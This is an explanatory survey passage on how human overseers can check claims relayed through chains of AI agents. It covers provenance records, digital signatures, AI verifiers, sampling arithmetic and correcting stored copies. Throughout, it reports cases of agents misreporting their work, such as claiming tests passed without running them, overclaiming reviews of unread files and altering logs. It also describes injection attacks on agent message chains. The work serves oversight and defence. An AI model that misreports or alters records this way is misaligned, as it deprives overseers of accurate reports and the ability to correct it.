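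How good a panel looks also depends on what it is compared with. Liu's panel looks good partly because Liu compared it with repeated samples from one model, while Kohli and Manrique and colleagues compared theirs with the best member, which they could identify only because they had an answer key. Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, so these results are compatible. Voting makes sense when nobody knows which model to trust, but it is a poor choice when a company has good evidence that one model is much better than the rest.

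To check the billing patch, the manager could ask three AI reviewers to work out separately the exact total that the patched software should charge on each of ten difficult invoices. This is better than asking "Is the patch safe?", because any two reviewers that get a yes-or-no question wrong will give the same answer. If all three reach the same ten totals, they are very unlikely to have done so by chance, though they could share a misunderstanding, such as applying the same outdated tax rate. If their totals differ, the manager learns which invoices need a closer look, which three answers of "yes" would have hidden.

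## Keeping the source attached to the claim

A manager who asks several AI reviewers about the billing patch still has to take their reports on trust. Another approach is to attach a provenance record to each claim. The record stays with the claim through every relay, so the person at the end can see who first made the claim and what supported it.

### A record for the billing tests

A useful record holds the exact claim, its support status, its source, the evidence for it and the history of its hops. The subagent's report on the 50 tests contained both an observation and a guess, so it needs two records:

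| Field | The test counts | The explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | "48 of 50 tests passed. Two did not run." | "The test server was down." |
| Support status | Observed | Guessed, not checked |
| Source | Test subagent | Test subagent |
| Evidence | The test log | None |
| History | Subagent → orchestrator → summariser, wording unchanged | Subagent → orchestrator → summariser, wording unchanged |

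A single record for the whole report would have to give both claims the same status.

The summariser can still write one line for the manager. But "the patch is verified" is a new claim, so it needs a new record with the summariser listed as its source. The new record could cite no evidence except the two records above, which show only that 48 tests passed.

The history field lists the relays but not how reliable they are. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes grading each relay, borrowing from the Islamic tradition of recording who passed on each saying of the Prophet and judging how reliable each narrator was. It rates a chain by its weakest member, with an exception for corroborated claims. This rule is too generous when errors accumulate. If three relays each independently flip 5% of yes/no reports, the source's version arrives only 86% of the time.

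### Unaltered, correctly attributed and true

An overseer might want a guarantee that a relayed claim is unaltered, that the named source made it, and that it is true. A report can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a relay could copy test counts exactly but credit them to the wrong subagent, or name the right subagent but change a count from 48 to 50. Even if the wording and source are both correct, the claim is false if the subagent misread its log.

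A provenance record can help show who made a claim and whether it was altered, but not whether it is true. At best, it makes the relayed report as reliable as the original source. For the report to be more reliable than its source, someone has to examine the evidence the record cites.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between origin and correctness. It proposes that before agents carry out an action, they attach a mathematical proof that the action meets certain conditions. This could provide some assurance of truth, but only for conditions that someone can state precisely, which might include "the invoice total equals the sum of its lines" but not "the patch is safe."

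### Who fills in the record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and what evidence they use. It distinguishes links that software records automatically, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. The software that runs the agents can record that the orchestrator received the subagent's message, but no log can record that the message *supports* "the patch is verified", because someone has to judge that from what the words mean. An agent's own citation is the weakest kind of link, since the source it cites may not support the claim.

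In the billing record, software could fill in the source and the history and attach the test log. The manager needs the support status most, but it may be the least reliable field, because it would normally come from the subagent, which could write "observed" without having opened the log.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against simply logging more. To find out whether a message influenced a decision, an investigator usually has to rerun the step with the message changed or removed. A false message can influence a decision without justifying it, so people need to assess justification separately, by labeling examples according to an agreed standard.

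Most existing systems record only part of what an overseer would need. Some link the claims in an answer to retrieved documents, but don't cover tools or messages between agents. Others track whether untrusted text influenced a tool call, but often don't check whether the evidence supports a claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues catalogue 25 benchmark entries, none of which tests the whole path from evidence to final answer and its consequences. They also found no mention of tamper protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared, so whoever operates the agents could edit, shorten or reorder the logs. This matters much more to an outside auditor than to a developer looking for a bug. The agents may also alter records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

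The review started from 15 works and followed citations, so it may have missed systems that do better.

### Five small models pass on unsupported claims

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether records change how agents pass claims along. They used claims from a fact-checking dataset that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents, all with the same instruction to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent. No agent received new evidence, and no one verified the claims.

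In the text-only version, each agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the other version, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and returned all of these in JSON. The five open models (Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3) were small by current standards, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model in all five places, and a mixed chain used the five models in the order listed. A separate classifier compared each output with the original claim.

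| Result after five agents | Same model, text only | Same model, with records | Mixed, text only | Mixed, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Kept the claim but added to it | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Kept only part of it | 3.9% | 0.04% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted it | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Lost it in some other way | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |

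The records also nearly eliminated unsupported additions. In the mixed chain, the average share of an output's content with no support in the original claim or the evidence fell from 59% to 3%.

The improvement is large, but the agents may just have copied the claim. With records, the first three agents in the mixed chain kept the meaning every time, and their outputs had a distance of 0.000 from the original, which is what exact copying would produce. An agent asked to summarise a single sentence may rephrase or expand it, whereas an agent given a filled-in form can return it unchanged. Cao and Dou didn't test a form without the support status and source, or plain text with an instruction to copy, so we can't tell whether the provenance information made any difference. Zeng's copying instruction also worked well without such records.

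Copying may be what an overseer wants for a test count. But a summariser that has to fit 200 claims on one page can't copy them all, and the experiment doesn't show whether records would help in that case.

The mixed chain is also weak evidence that mixing models is harmful, because Cao and Dou tested the models in only one order. More than half of the chain's text-only loss occurred at Mistral, where the share of claims that kept their original meaning fell from 79% to 42%. Mistral may relay claims poorly in general, or it may have had trouble with text that three other models had already rewritten.

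Another possible explanation is that models distort a claim most the first time they rewrite it. In the text-only chains with a single model, the share of claims that kept their meaning fell by 25 percentage points at the first agent and only 12 more over the next four. In a mixed chain, every model is rewriting the claim for the first time. Qwen kept the meaning of 94% of claims when it came first, which implies that the other four models averaged about 70%. If each model had distorted claims at the same rate in the mixed chain, at most about 22% would have kept their meaning, so the actual 31% is not surprisingly low.

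The figures for how well the records survived are also easy to misread, because Cao and Dou checked whether each agent preserved the record it had just received, not whether the record stayed intact along the whole chain. Mistral passed this check 64.6% of the time and Granite, the next agent, 99.9%. The figures for the five stages imply that only about 64% of mixed chains passed at every stage, despite the 99.9% at the final stage. For the single-model chains, the same calculation gives between 52% and 84%. Some failures may have been minor, such as a wrong count of hops, and the claim itself usually kept its meaning.

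A chain that preserves unsupported claims better isn't necessarily more truthful, since some of the text-only outputs that contradicted the original claim may have been correct. It helps an overseer because the claim can arrive labeled as unsupported.

### Quotation, typed fields and signatures

Models don't always preserve a record, so it helps to make relays quote their sources word for word, because an ordinary program can then search the source for each quotation. This catches invented quotations and altered wording, but a relay can still change the meaning through where it begins or ends a quotation. For example, "the test server was down" is an exact quotation from "probably because the test server was down", but it leaves out the uncertainty.

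A typed field accepts only certain values. If the support status must be "observed", "inferred" or "guessed", a program can reject a record that leaves it blank. A relay then can't silently drop the status, though it can still enter the wrong one.

A digital signature protects a message after someone has signed it. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested this by changing single characters in signed messages and by signing messages with the wrong agent's key. The check rejected all 900 altered messages and all 600 with the wrong key. Each agent needs its own secret key, because if all the agents share one, the code can show that a message is unaltered but not which agent wrote it.

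A signature also makes summarising harder, because even a harmless change of wording invalidates it. A relay can attach the signed original to its summary, but the signature covers only the original.

Who holds the signing key also matters. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs an agent keeps the key and signs for it, so the agent can't forge a signature or easily disown a signed entry. What the agent submits can still be false. *PCM* (2026) points out that an agent that signs its own results can label them however it likes, and proposes a separate signer that checks certain claims against events the signer took part in. For example, the signer confirms that a person approved an action only if that person answered "approve" to a request the signer had created.

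The billing company could do something similar by having its test software sign the counts before any AI system reads them. The manager would then no longer have to rely on the subagent's reading of the log.

### Errors that come before the signature

Chen and colleagues also measured how much signing helps when agents must act on the messages. Their chains carry a user's requirements down to the agents, while the billing chain carries results up to a person, but the relays can fail in the same ways. An orchestrator read a fictional business request and listed its mandatory requirements. Two workers proposed settings, and a merging agent made the final decision.

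In the basic version, the orchestrator sent its list as structured JSON. In the checked version, the orchestrator had to quote each requirement exactly and restate it as a rule. A program discarded any item whose quotation did not appear in the request, and later tested the decision against the remaining rules. If the decision broke a rule, the merging agent had one chance to correct it before the system refused to act. The signed version added a signature to the checked list.

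The table gives the share of runs in which the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's requirements.

| Model and condition | Structured list | Checked list | Checked and signed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no attack | 56% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, list altered on the way | 92% | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, line inserted before signing | 79% | 42% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no attack | 3% | 11% | 11% |
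| gpt-oss-20b, list altered on the way | 83% | 50% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, line inserted before signing | 72% | 81% | 64% |
| gemma-4-12b, no attack | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| gemma-4-12b, list altered on the way | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b, line inserted before signing | 97% | 100% | 97% |

Signing the list stopped every attempt to alter it on its way to the other agents, as expected from how signatures work. The system refused to act when the list had been altered, so it completed none of those tasks. Without a signature, the program checked decisions against the attacker's forged rule and often approved them. In these runs, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions 83% of the time with or without an AI checker, which had received the same forged list.

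Many errors occurred before any list was signed. With no attacker, Qwen's lists contained 139 correctly quoted items, but the orchestrator had marked 54 of them as mandatory when they were only preferences. A subagent might make a similar error by quoting its own guess and labeling it "observed". When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen's system a correct signed list, it made no unsafe decisions, either without an attack or in the attacks they tried with that list.

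Switching from free text to JSON reduced Qwen's unsafe decisions only slightly, from 63% of runs to 56%. The other two models made few unsafe decisions with JSON when nobody attacked them, and did slightly worse with checked lists. The paper attributes gpt-oss-20b's worse result to the program enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly.

An attacker could exploit this weakness by adding a single line to the text that the orchestrator read, such as a false notice that the user had withdrawn a requirement. The quotation check couldn't catch it, because the line was in the text. Every unsafe decision that the signed version made under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the program signed it.

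Chen and colleagues then designed further checks to run before signing, which blocked all the unsafe decisions that the inserted lines had caused. The most useful check searched the user's text for obligations, marked by words such as "must", that had no valid item in the list. For the billing report, a similar program could sign only accounts that cover at least 50 tests.

The checks also refused 46% of harmless requests with Qwen, 11% with gpt-oss-20b and 22% with gemma-4-12b. Many of those runs would have failed even without the checks, and only 4 of Qwen's 22 refusals blocked a correct decision. The researchers took some of the checks' trigger words from their own attacks, so a different attack might get through. The tasks were also small, with three settings and two requirements each, and none of the models was a flagship.

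In the billing chain, signing "tests pass" would therefore preserve the orchestrator's mistake. Signing the subagent's counts before the orchestrator receives them is more useful, and it is better still if the test software signs them.

### Whether readers act on the evidence

An accurate record can still have no effect on the person who reads it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a model's answer and its source papers into separate claims. The interface shows which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and what the answer left out.

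Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA took part in a test of PaperTrail. Each edited two drafts that a language model had written about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that opened the relevant passage. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per draft.

| Average result | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
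| Similarity of final text to the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own work (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability of the interface | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the model less when they used PaperTrail, but they did not edit its draft significantly more. Over half mentioned a lack of time, and some complained about slow responses and a cluttered screen. One said the time limit had made them rely on the AI more and check less. Such conditions are probably common for overseers too.

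Seeing the evidence may be only part of why participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail. They also found PaperTrail harder to use, so some may have trusted the model less out of annoyance rather than caution. With either interface, participants who rated it as less usable tended to trust the model less (a correlation of about 0.7).

The amount of editing is also an imperfect measure of checking. A reader might check every claim and change nothing because the draft is sound, or rewrite whole paragraphs without correcting an error. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess whether the final texts were more accurate. They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as rushing through the tasks or slow software. The remaining 26 are too few to rule out a modest effect on editing.

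AI models also produced PaperTrail's links between claims and evidence, so a missing link didn't prove that a claim was unsupported. The model might have missed the relevant passage, and participants couldn't easily tell whether it had.

A company's approval software could block a patch while any required test has the status "did not run", so that safety doesn't depend on managers noticing every warning in a record. The program in *Signed but Not Safe* similarly blocked decisions that broke a rule. This check would have stopped the billing patch even if the manager had approved it out of habit. But it depends on a correct status field, and people will look for ways around it if it blocks too many harmless patches.

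## Checking a report against its original source

An overseer who doubts the record attached to an important claim can check the original source. A manager who opens the subagent's report learns that 48 tests passed and two did not run, whatever the orchestrator and the summariser wrote.

Checking a report against its original source removes the relays' errors but not the source's. In the earlier worked example, it would raise the likelihood ratio of a "pass" from 4.7 after two relays back to the source's 9. Raising it above 9 takes new evidence, such as a result from a second tester that doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

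The new evidence also has to be relevant to the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. The agent's test would probably have passed again if someone had rerun it, but starting the plugin revealed the fault.

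### Five ways to check

| Check | Source was wrong | Relay changed the content | Relay dropped the support status | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the raw record | Caught if the record shows it | Caught | Caught | Minutes for one claim, weeks for a long run |
| Ask the source again | Caught if the source looks again | Caught if it answers accurately | Caught if it answers accurately | A few exchanges |
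| Rerun the work | Caught unless the rerun repeats the mistake | Caught if the results differ | A fresh observation replaces the missing status | The price of doing the work again |
| AI verifier that sees the source | Caught if the record shows it | Usually caught | Usually caught | About $0.21 and 30 seconds in one test |
| AI verifier that sees only the report | Missed | Caught only if the report contradicts itself | Missed | About $0.02 and 14 seconds in the same test |

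None of these checks reliably catches the fourth failure, in which a reader misjudges a sound report. Reading the raw record may correct a misunderstanding, but a manager who approves reports out of habit can ignore a verifier's warning as easily as the report itself.

**Reading the raw record** can show that a source misread its own evidence. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That line shows that the check ran but doesn't rule out errors, and a later check found one. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) includes a case even closer to the billing example. An agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log showed that it had only read files and searched through the tests without running them.

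The record can also be wrong, and readers are poor at noticing. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one careful alteration to each of 115 agent records. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records as altered, and 10% of the untouched ones. The AI reader that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Records can lose content even without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left out tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed the gap.

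A second record solves most of this problem. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of what passed between the model and the software running it, then checked each account against the other. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed the comparison rules in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. But a company has to set up the second log before the work starts, so it can't use this method on a run that finished without one.

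**Asking the source again** works best when the question makes the source recheck the evidence. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 after it added four. When the user asked how, the agent counted the files and found ten. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, handling a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (medians 3 and 5.6). These figures include repairs but leave out the time users spent reading and thinking. They also come only from cases in which the agent admitted the problem, so they don't show how often an agent will admit one.

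"Which line of the log shows this?" is a better question to ask an agent than "Are you sure?" In the simulated marketplace of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read a valid ledger within the previous simulated day. Some claims, however, have no record to check. The agents also made 70 false claims about deliveries of goods, which no available tool could verify because the inventory showed only current stock.

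**Rerunning the work** suits tests, because two sets of counts are easy to compare, but it is harder for written answers. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), a check that compared reruns by text similarity missed 26 of 29 confidently wrong answers, and 27 when it used five reruns instead of one. Text similarity is a weak test because a wrong answer about a battle closely resembles a right one. The cost of rerunning also varies widely. The company can rerun 50 tests cheaply, but nobody would repeat the $400,000 analysis of the Hugging Face attack without good reason.

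### What an AI verifier needs to see

An AI verifier can read far more of the record than a person can. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested several verifiers on 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent. One run in each pair contained a planted fault, such as a fabricated claim or a change that silently failed to save, and the other was clean. All the verifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

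| Verifier | What it could inspect besides the agent's response | Faults caught | False alarms | Cost and time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Log and final state of the files and data | 97% | 2% | $0.21, 30 seconds |
| Autorubric with log | Log | 84% | 13% | $0.26, 14 seconds |
| Gandalf with log | Log and final state | 74% | 7% | $0.99, 66 seconds |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% | $0.67, 140 seconds |
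| Autorubric | Nothing | 51% | 68% | $0.02, 14 seconds |

The verifier that saw only the agent's response raised an alarm more often on clean runs than on faulty ones, so an alarm was slight evidence that the run was sound, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. An alarm from Sauron, the verifier that Sanayei and colleagues designed, had a ratio of almost 50. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports a similar pattern for automated research. AI auditors that read only the final paper did about as well as chance at spotting flawed methods, and did much better with the logs and code.

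Even with the log, Gandalf missed a quarter of the faults, so access to it doesn't guarantee a good check. Sauron searches the log and the final state for relevant passages, and a separate step then compares each finding with the passage it cites. In a smaller test, hiding the log lowered Sauron's F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms) by 0.15. Removing the separate comparison lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Most of the benefit came from seeing the log. Sauron's designers also built the fault test, and all the test's runs came from one model, so the detection rate may be lower on other work.

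Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real coding sessions, 37% of which contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's own records. They gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs and asked it to find such claims. It found 60% of them with a plain request and 87% with a procedure built around known kinds of misreporting. With the procedure, 91% of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly.

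Those alarms would be less reliable where unfaithful claims are rarer. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If only 5% were unfaithful, about a third of the improved detector's alarms would be false.

Errors in the log can also mislead a verifier. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), a strong AI judge wrongly accepted 25% of failed video clips. When the log also contained a weaker checker's verdicts, it accepted 69%. A company should therefore give its verifier the test output without the orchestrator's note that the tests passed.

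Checking whether the source's work is correct is harder than comparing a report with a log. In one test from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI audits flagged only 30% of defective programs, along with 16% of correct ones. A verifier that reliably confirms "48 of 50 tests passed" may still miss a fault in the patch.

### How many claims to check

Suppose relays have altered 5% of the claims in a very long report, and an overseer checks some at random. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on an unaltered claim, so the chance that n checks all miss the altered ones is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered claim.

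| Share of claims altered | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of claims that were altered. It depends little on the length of the report unless the report is short. If a report has 200 claims and ten were altered, 51 checks are enough.

By the same arithmetic, an overseer who finds nothing in 59 checks can be 95% confident that the alteration rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. Likewise, Dai and colleagues had no false alarms on 84 clean records, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

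These figures assume that a check always recognises an altered claim. A checker that notices only half of the altered claims it examines needs 119 checks instead of 59. Even with perfect recognition, 59 checks of a report with 1,000 claims, 50 of them altered, would find only about three of the 50 on average.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a rare, serious alteration. If whether a patch is safe depends on one claim in 1,000, and a relay has altered it, 59 random checks have only a 5.9% chance of including it. An overseer who knows which claim matters can find the error by checking that one claim.

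An overseer can compare claims by multiplying the chance that each is wrong by the harm it would do. Suppose a report has 200 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. An error would cost $10 in any of the 195 minor claims and $10,000 in any of the five major ones. The expected loss is $97.50 from the minor claims and $2,500 from the major ones. If a check costs $5 and always prevents the loss, checking the major claims costs $25 and removes 96% of the expected loss. Checking 59 claims at random costs $295 and removes about 30% on average. Checking a minor claim isn't worthwhile, since it costs $5 to avoid an expected loss of 50 cents.

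Neither method finds omissions if the overseer starts from the report, because a missing claim can't be in the sample. To find omissions, the overseer has to pick entries from the source's record and check whether the report covers them. A manager who picked tests from the full list of 50 and looked for their results could discover that two never ran.

### Larger models and more roles

A company with a larger checking budget could pay for a bigger model or have several models check each claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 real-world claims. For each claim, every procedure received the same mix of evidence collected by human annotators and passages written for other claims, and none could search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

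In the most elaborate procedure, the Tribunal, two roles quoted passages that supported or refuted the claim, and a program checked whether the quotations were genuine. An auditor then judged what each quotation established, without knowing what the other roles had said it proved. The program either derived a verdict from the remaining quotations or abstained.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
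|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One judge, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Vote of five by the smaller judge | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal of the smaller model | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Smaller judge, overruled when the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 | About 21,000 | 157 |

Pavlíček and colleagues gained about three percentage points by using five times the computation, whether they used it for repetition or for separate roles. Both gains are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the vote runs from 0.3 to 6.7 points and the interval for the combined procedure starts at zero. The Tribunal did badly alone mainly because it abstained on 132 claims. Using an auditor from a different model family didn't make the auditor's errors more independent of the judge's.

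The larger judge had a low score, but when it reached a decision, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller judge. It answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming them. The smaller judge accepted the claim, which matched the answer key, while the larger one answered "not enough information". An overseer who needs evidence for every part of a claim might prefer the stricter reading. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed the instructions with the smaller model, which may have favoured it.

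They then removed the real evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The smaller judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, the larger one on 21, and the Tribunal on 38. One of the Tribunal's verdicts was that a passage about a prank website called React 365 refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The program accepted the Tribunal's quotation from that passage because it was genuine, even though it had nothing to do with the claim.

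All four models in the study were fairly small and had step-by-step reasoning switched off, so their scores are weak evidence of how current flagship models would perform. But the modest gains suggest that a company should first make sure its verifier can access the right record. Removing access to the log hurt Sauron far more than removing the extra checking step.

### Correcting every copy

Finding an error doesn't remove it from the other places it has reached. The manager might correct the summary but leave "tests pass" in the orchestrator's notes, and the next agent to read those notes could repeat the error.

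*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026), a single-author preprint, models this problem. In its model, a system holds 16 copies of one fact, and 14 are wrong. In an ordinary update, the system reads three copies at random and writes the majority answer over a randomly chosen copy. If most copies are wrong, these updates tend to spread the error. A check instead writes the correct value over a randomly chosen copy. Ordinary updates pause during a series of checks and then resume.

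The tipping point is eight wrong copies, half of the total. Each check leaves any particular wrong copy untouched with probability 15/16, so after k checks an average of 14 × (15/16)ᵏ copies are still wrong. Nine checks bring this average to 7.8, just below the tipping point. But the actual number varies, and later changes are also random, so the system has only about a 52% chance of eventually becoming entirely correct. Raising that chance to 95% takes 23 checks.

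Many of these checks are wasted because copies are chosen at random and some are already correct. Checking each of the 16 copies once would fix them all. Reading the correct value once and writing it to every copy would take even less work. Gupta recommends this wherever a system allows it, so the figure of 23 applies only to systems that can't choose which copies to correct.

Gupta also tested whether the timing of checks matters when language models do the updating, and found no clear difference between schedules. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano each worked through 18 tasks under three schedules, with 12 checks at the start, at the end or spread throughout. GPT-4.1 mini finished with an average of 34% of copies wrong when the checks came at the start and 60% when they were spread out. For GPT-4.1 nano, the figures were 51% and 42%. The intervals for all four planned comparisons included zero.

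The billing company should correct the orchestrator's notes, the summary and any other file that repeats the claim, all from the same reading of the log. In Yang and colleagues' case of the miscounted task list, the agent had also written the wrong total into a status file, so it had to correct both the file and its answer to the user.

### When nobody can read everything

Overseers can object that tracing claims to their sources brings back the problem summaries were meant to solve. Nobody will spend sixteen weeks reading the record of one run, and people would soon ignore a rule requiring it.

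An overseer needs to trace only the claims that would change their decision if they were false. For the billing patch, the manager needs to know whether all 50 tests ran, whether they passed, and whether they tested the version about to be released. Three short checks could answer these questions. Yang and colleagues likewise advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what they accept, merge, deploy or build on. They contrast a harmless miscount with a false report that a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a program). That pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

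Claims of success deserve more checking than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of their work and found nine reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, though with so few reports the true rate of contradiction could be as high as 13%.

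Checking only the important claims in a report can miss the decisive fact, because the report may not mention it. In tests described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs produced a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. An overseer who picked claims to check from such a report would not know to check the unread file.

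It is therefore safer to list what must be true before reading the report. The manager can write "all 50 tests ran" on the list and check the log to see whether they did, even if the summary doesn't mention any tests. A program can do some of this checking by comparing the files an agent had to read with the files it opened.

The list can still be incomplete. A manager who has never thought about invoices dated 29 February won't ask whether anyone tested them. A relay that misleads on purpose could also learn which claims the manager always checks and put its false statements elsewhere. Randomly checking a few of the remaining claims raises the chance of catching those statements, and may also reveal a kind of error that the manager hadn't thought to look for.
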